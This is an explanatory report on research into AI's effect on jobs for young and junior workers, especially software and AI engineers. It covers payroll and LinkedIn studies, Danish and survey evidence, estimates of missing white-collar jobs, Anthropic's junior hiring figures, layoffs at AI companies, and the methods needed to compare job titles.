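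Base salaries grew at similar rates regardless of workers' age or exposure to AI, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. Software development was a slight exception, as young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT came out. Companies may have cut back most on lower-paid junior hires, which would raise the young developers' average without anyone getting a rise.

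The losses among young people are also small relative to the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread job losses.

### Comparing jobs within the same company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same company in the same month, because young people in AI-exposed jobs might work for companies that were doing badly. If a company cut its junior software jobs by 25% and its junior warehouse jobs by 10%, the comparison would count only the relative drop in software jobs, about 17% (0.75 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.83), since the company's general troubles affected both groups.

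In the 2025 edition, this method gave the headline result, a relative fall of 16% for young workers in the most exposed jobs. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. The new estimates still point to a fall, but they vary more with the choice of companies and some are imprecise, so the within-company evidence is weaker than it looked in 2025. The headline figure has grown to 19%, but it no longer controls for the employer.

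Job losses were linked to automated use of AI, where people have Anthropic's Claude models do tasks for them, but not to collaborative use, where people work on tasks with Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for every standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between occupations) of extra automated use. The fall was about 4% for those aged 26 to 30 and close to nothing for those over 40. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where collaborative use was common.

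Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. New computing graduates have mostly textbook knowledge, and the same would be true of new AI engineers.

### Companies that adopt AI

Occupations differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so another approach is to compare companies that adopted AI with companies that didn't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 companies. The figures below come from the paper's May 2026 version.

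The study looked for job postings for "GenAI integrators", people who put generative AI into a company's work or keep it running there. It searched the postings for keywords, then used a language model to check whether each job really involved this work. A company with at least one such posting counted as an adopter. Only 3.7% of companies qualified, but they employed about 16% of the workers, so on average they were about five times as large as the others.

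From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar paths at companies that adopted AI and those that didn't. From early 2023 it fell at adopters relative to non-adopters, and the gap reached about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in trend. The gap was also about 9% when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared junior with senior staff inside the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole company.

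They found several signs that AI was involved:

- At adopting companies, junior employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to the less exposed ones.
- Tasks that AI can do disappeared from junior job adverts more than other tasks did, but not from senior ones.
- The fall started about two quarters after a company's first integrator posting, with no sign of it beforehand.

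Most of the fall in junior jobs came from slower hiring. Fewer juniors also left the adopting companies, but the drop in departures was far too small to offset the drop in hiring.

Job postings are an imperfect measure of adoption because engineers can use coding agents for months before their employer advertises for anyone to manage the agents. These companies would count as non-adopters, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. But a company that advertises for an integrator may be reorganising in other ways that also reduce its need for juniors.

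Many integrators in the study would presumably be called AI engineers, and the companies that create these jobs are the ones cutting back on juniors. That change could benefit experienced engineers, but graduates hoping to start as AI engineers would be applying to companies that now hire fewer beginners.

Junior employment started to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before the tool could have automated much of anyone's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. Something else may also have caused the early part of the fall. If companies did stop hiring because they expected too much of AI, some junior jobs could come back. But agents can now do most of the programming in many projects, so companies have less reason to reverse those decisions than they would have had in 2023.

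### Other explanations for the slump

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that pay off years later, including many software projects. A change to US tax law in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent the money. Any of these could have reduced junior hiring without AI.

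Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adding controls to their estimates. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, at companies with records going back to 2018.

| What the estimate controls for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
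| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How often adverts offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three together | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. But its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rises hurt software companies. In a different test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at adopting companies was more sensitive to interest rates.

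Controlling for education makes a much bigger difference, halving the gap, and with all three controls the gap could plausibly be zero. The smaller figures are better if the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' education, or if demand for graduates fell for other reasons. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The data aren't enough to tell which is right.

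Over-hiring is the most plausible alternative explanation for software. The researchers tested it by removing computer occupations from the sample, and then technology companies. The gap hardly changed, so the pattern extends well beyond technology. The test is much weaker evidence about why companies hire fewer young developers, because other exposed occupations could be losing jobs to AI while software is mostly recovering from a boom.

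Some of the decline started early. Frank and colleagues found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that prospects in exposed jobs were worsening before ChatGPT was released. In the payroll data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points only reversed the pandemic gain.

The other 17 points are harder to explain as a correction. Young workers in exposed jobs were back at about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and kept falling behind for more than three years, even after interest rates started to come down. The Stanford lab thinks that non-AI causes probably drove the declines before 2024, and that the evidence for an AI effect is stronger after that.

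Remote work might also have hurt beginners, because colleagues can train them more easily in person. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could and still found a link. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings, while Brynjolfsson's team used payroll records.

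### Evidence of small effects

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large surveys about AI chatbots to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But the study found no effect on earnings or hours when it compared changes among workplaces and workers that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that had not.

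Their estimates are precise. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption, including for heavy users, companies that had invested a lot, and early-career jobs.

The Danish and American findings may both be accurate for their own countries. Danish employers may adjust more slowly, and Denmark didn't have the same technology boom and slump. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were also far less capable than today's coding agents. The Danish results are good evidence that chatbots alone didn't eliminate many jobs quickly, but weak evidence of what agents will do to programming.

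National surveys in the United States also show smaller effects than the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data over a similar period. ADP's customers include proportionally more large companies and fewer small ones than the whole economy, so some of the missing juniors may have found jobs at employers outside the sample.

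The ADP data and the Census survey almost agree on professional, information and financial services, where most software engineers work. The gap there was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the Census survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the payroll study's measure to the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. It found young workers in exposed jobs about 13% behind the others, compared with 19% in the payroll data. The survey interviews few people in this group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%.

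Employers give a more positive account. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* is based on a survey of nearly 1,500 US executives and hiring managers in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

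This contradicts the payroll data less than it seems to, because the survey counts employers while payroll data count jobs. If nine small companies each hire one more junior and a large one hires 500 fewer, 90% of employers have increased junior hiring, but there are 491 fewer junior jobs. The survey also covers every industry, including many that hire few programmers.

### The missing office jobs

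The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US published a wider estimate in November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It compares the actual number of US white-collar jobs with the number expected if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. It estimates that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the trend implied.

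White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the decline to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its old pace, so it isn't a count of jobs that AI destroyed. A trend drawn through different years would give a different number. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. *Rough time for office workers* (2026), an earlier analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, attributed falling office employment to a mixture of past over-hiring, streamlining and automation.

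The report's figures on entry-level jobs are more modest. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. An average share of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Across the whole economy, the entry-level share hardly changed.

Changes at the big technology companies look much larger. Their hiring of new graduates has fallen by more than half since 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Minnesota's public careers service, CareerForce. Graduates now make up 7% of hires, down from 15% before the pandemic. Since the share and the number both roughly halved, these companies must be hiring about as many people in total as they did then, but they are choosing more experienced ones.

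*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) presents data suggesting that computer science graduates face as tough a job market as people who graduated into a major recession.

Employers are also asking for more in entry-level adverts. PwC found adverts for beginners that required skills usually expected of senior staff. NPower (2026), a US charity that trains people for technology jobs, reports that employers want two to three years' experience from early-career candidates. People new to the field can't meet that requirement, whatever the job title. Entry-level postings are therefore a less reliable measure of openings for graduates, because some may go to people with three years' experience.

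### Junior staff at AI companies

AI work does not seem to protect beginners, even at a company that builds the models. DoNews' *AI正在打断职场的“晋升天梯”* (2026), a Chinese trade-press column, summarised figures that Anthropic published on its own workforce in October 2026. The junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Among new technical hires, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% in a year.

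Anthropic was growing quickly, so these figures don't mean that it dismissed junior staff or even that it employed fewer of them. If its technical staff had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of juniors would have risen from 210 to 280. But the company would have had to triple its technical hiring to hire as many juniors as the year before.

The column illustrates the shift with an online shop that an AI agent builds for a flash sale. The shop passes every test, but an experienced engineer then asks what happens if 20,000 people try to buy the last item at once, or if a customer clicks the refund button twice. Engineers learn to ask such questions largely by building and repairing systems themselves, work that agents now do. By August, agents at Anthropic were running for six times as many hours as the staff worked.

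If companies train few juniors now, there will be fewer senior engineers in ten years, and those who remain could earn more. No single company has much reason to prevent the shortage, because a junior it trains can leave for a competitor.

### Cuts to AI teams

AI staff have lost jobs in layoffs too. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, who led the division, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. The cuts affected research, product and infrastructure teams, but not the newer group that was building Meta's most advanced models and included many of the company's expensive recent recruits.

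Earlier that year, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, cut about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said it had expanded its generative AI work too quickly. Many people blame software layoffs on the same kind of over-hiring.

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 people who labelled data and helped to train its chatbot. Many of them had the title "AI tutor". The company said it wanted fewer generalists and many more specialists. An AI tutor's job has little in common with an engineer's, but the case shows that having "AI" in a job title can offer little job security.

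The three companies gave slow decisions, too much hiring and a change of plan as their reasons, and none said that AI had taken over the work. These cases show that AI teams have layoffs too, but not whether AI engineers are more or less likely to be laid off than software engineers. Announcements seldom list the titles of the people who left, and comparing layoff rates would also require the number of people who held each title beforehand.

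### What a comparison by title would need

Comparing layoffs by title would be hard because AI and software engineers may differ in experience. Suppose 20% of junior engineers and 2% of senior engineers lose their jobs in a year, whatever their title. If juniors make up 10% of AI engineers and 30% of software engineers, then 3.8% of AI engineers and 7.4% of software engineers lose their jobs. The AI title would seem to halve the risk, even though it has no effect in this example.

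Attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, is also hard to interpret because it usually combines people who were pushed out with people who left for something better. AI engineers could have higher attrition than software engineers even if their jobs are safer, because competitors may keep making them offers. Low attrition could mean either that people like their jobs or that they can't find another one.

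The evidence on young developers suggests that beginners who mainly write code are at risk. That may include junior AI engineers who connect language models to other programs, since they do much the same work. But the evidence can't show whether an AI title improves a beginner's chances, because the researchers group people by occupation code rather than job title. Growth in postings for AI titles can't show this either, since experienced engineers who already have jobs may fill those positions.

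The data for a direct comparison probably exist. ADP sorts workers into more than 7,000 standard job titles before researchers convert them to occupation codes, although titles are missing for about 30% of workers. LinkedIn profiles like those in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study give titles, employers and dates, so researchers could measure how long people with each title take to find another job after leaving one. They would need to compare people of the same age and level at the same kind of employer. They would also need to allow for people who keep an old job listed as current while they look for work, and for software engineers who add "AI" to their title to improve their chances of being hired.
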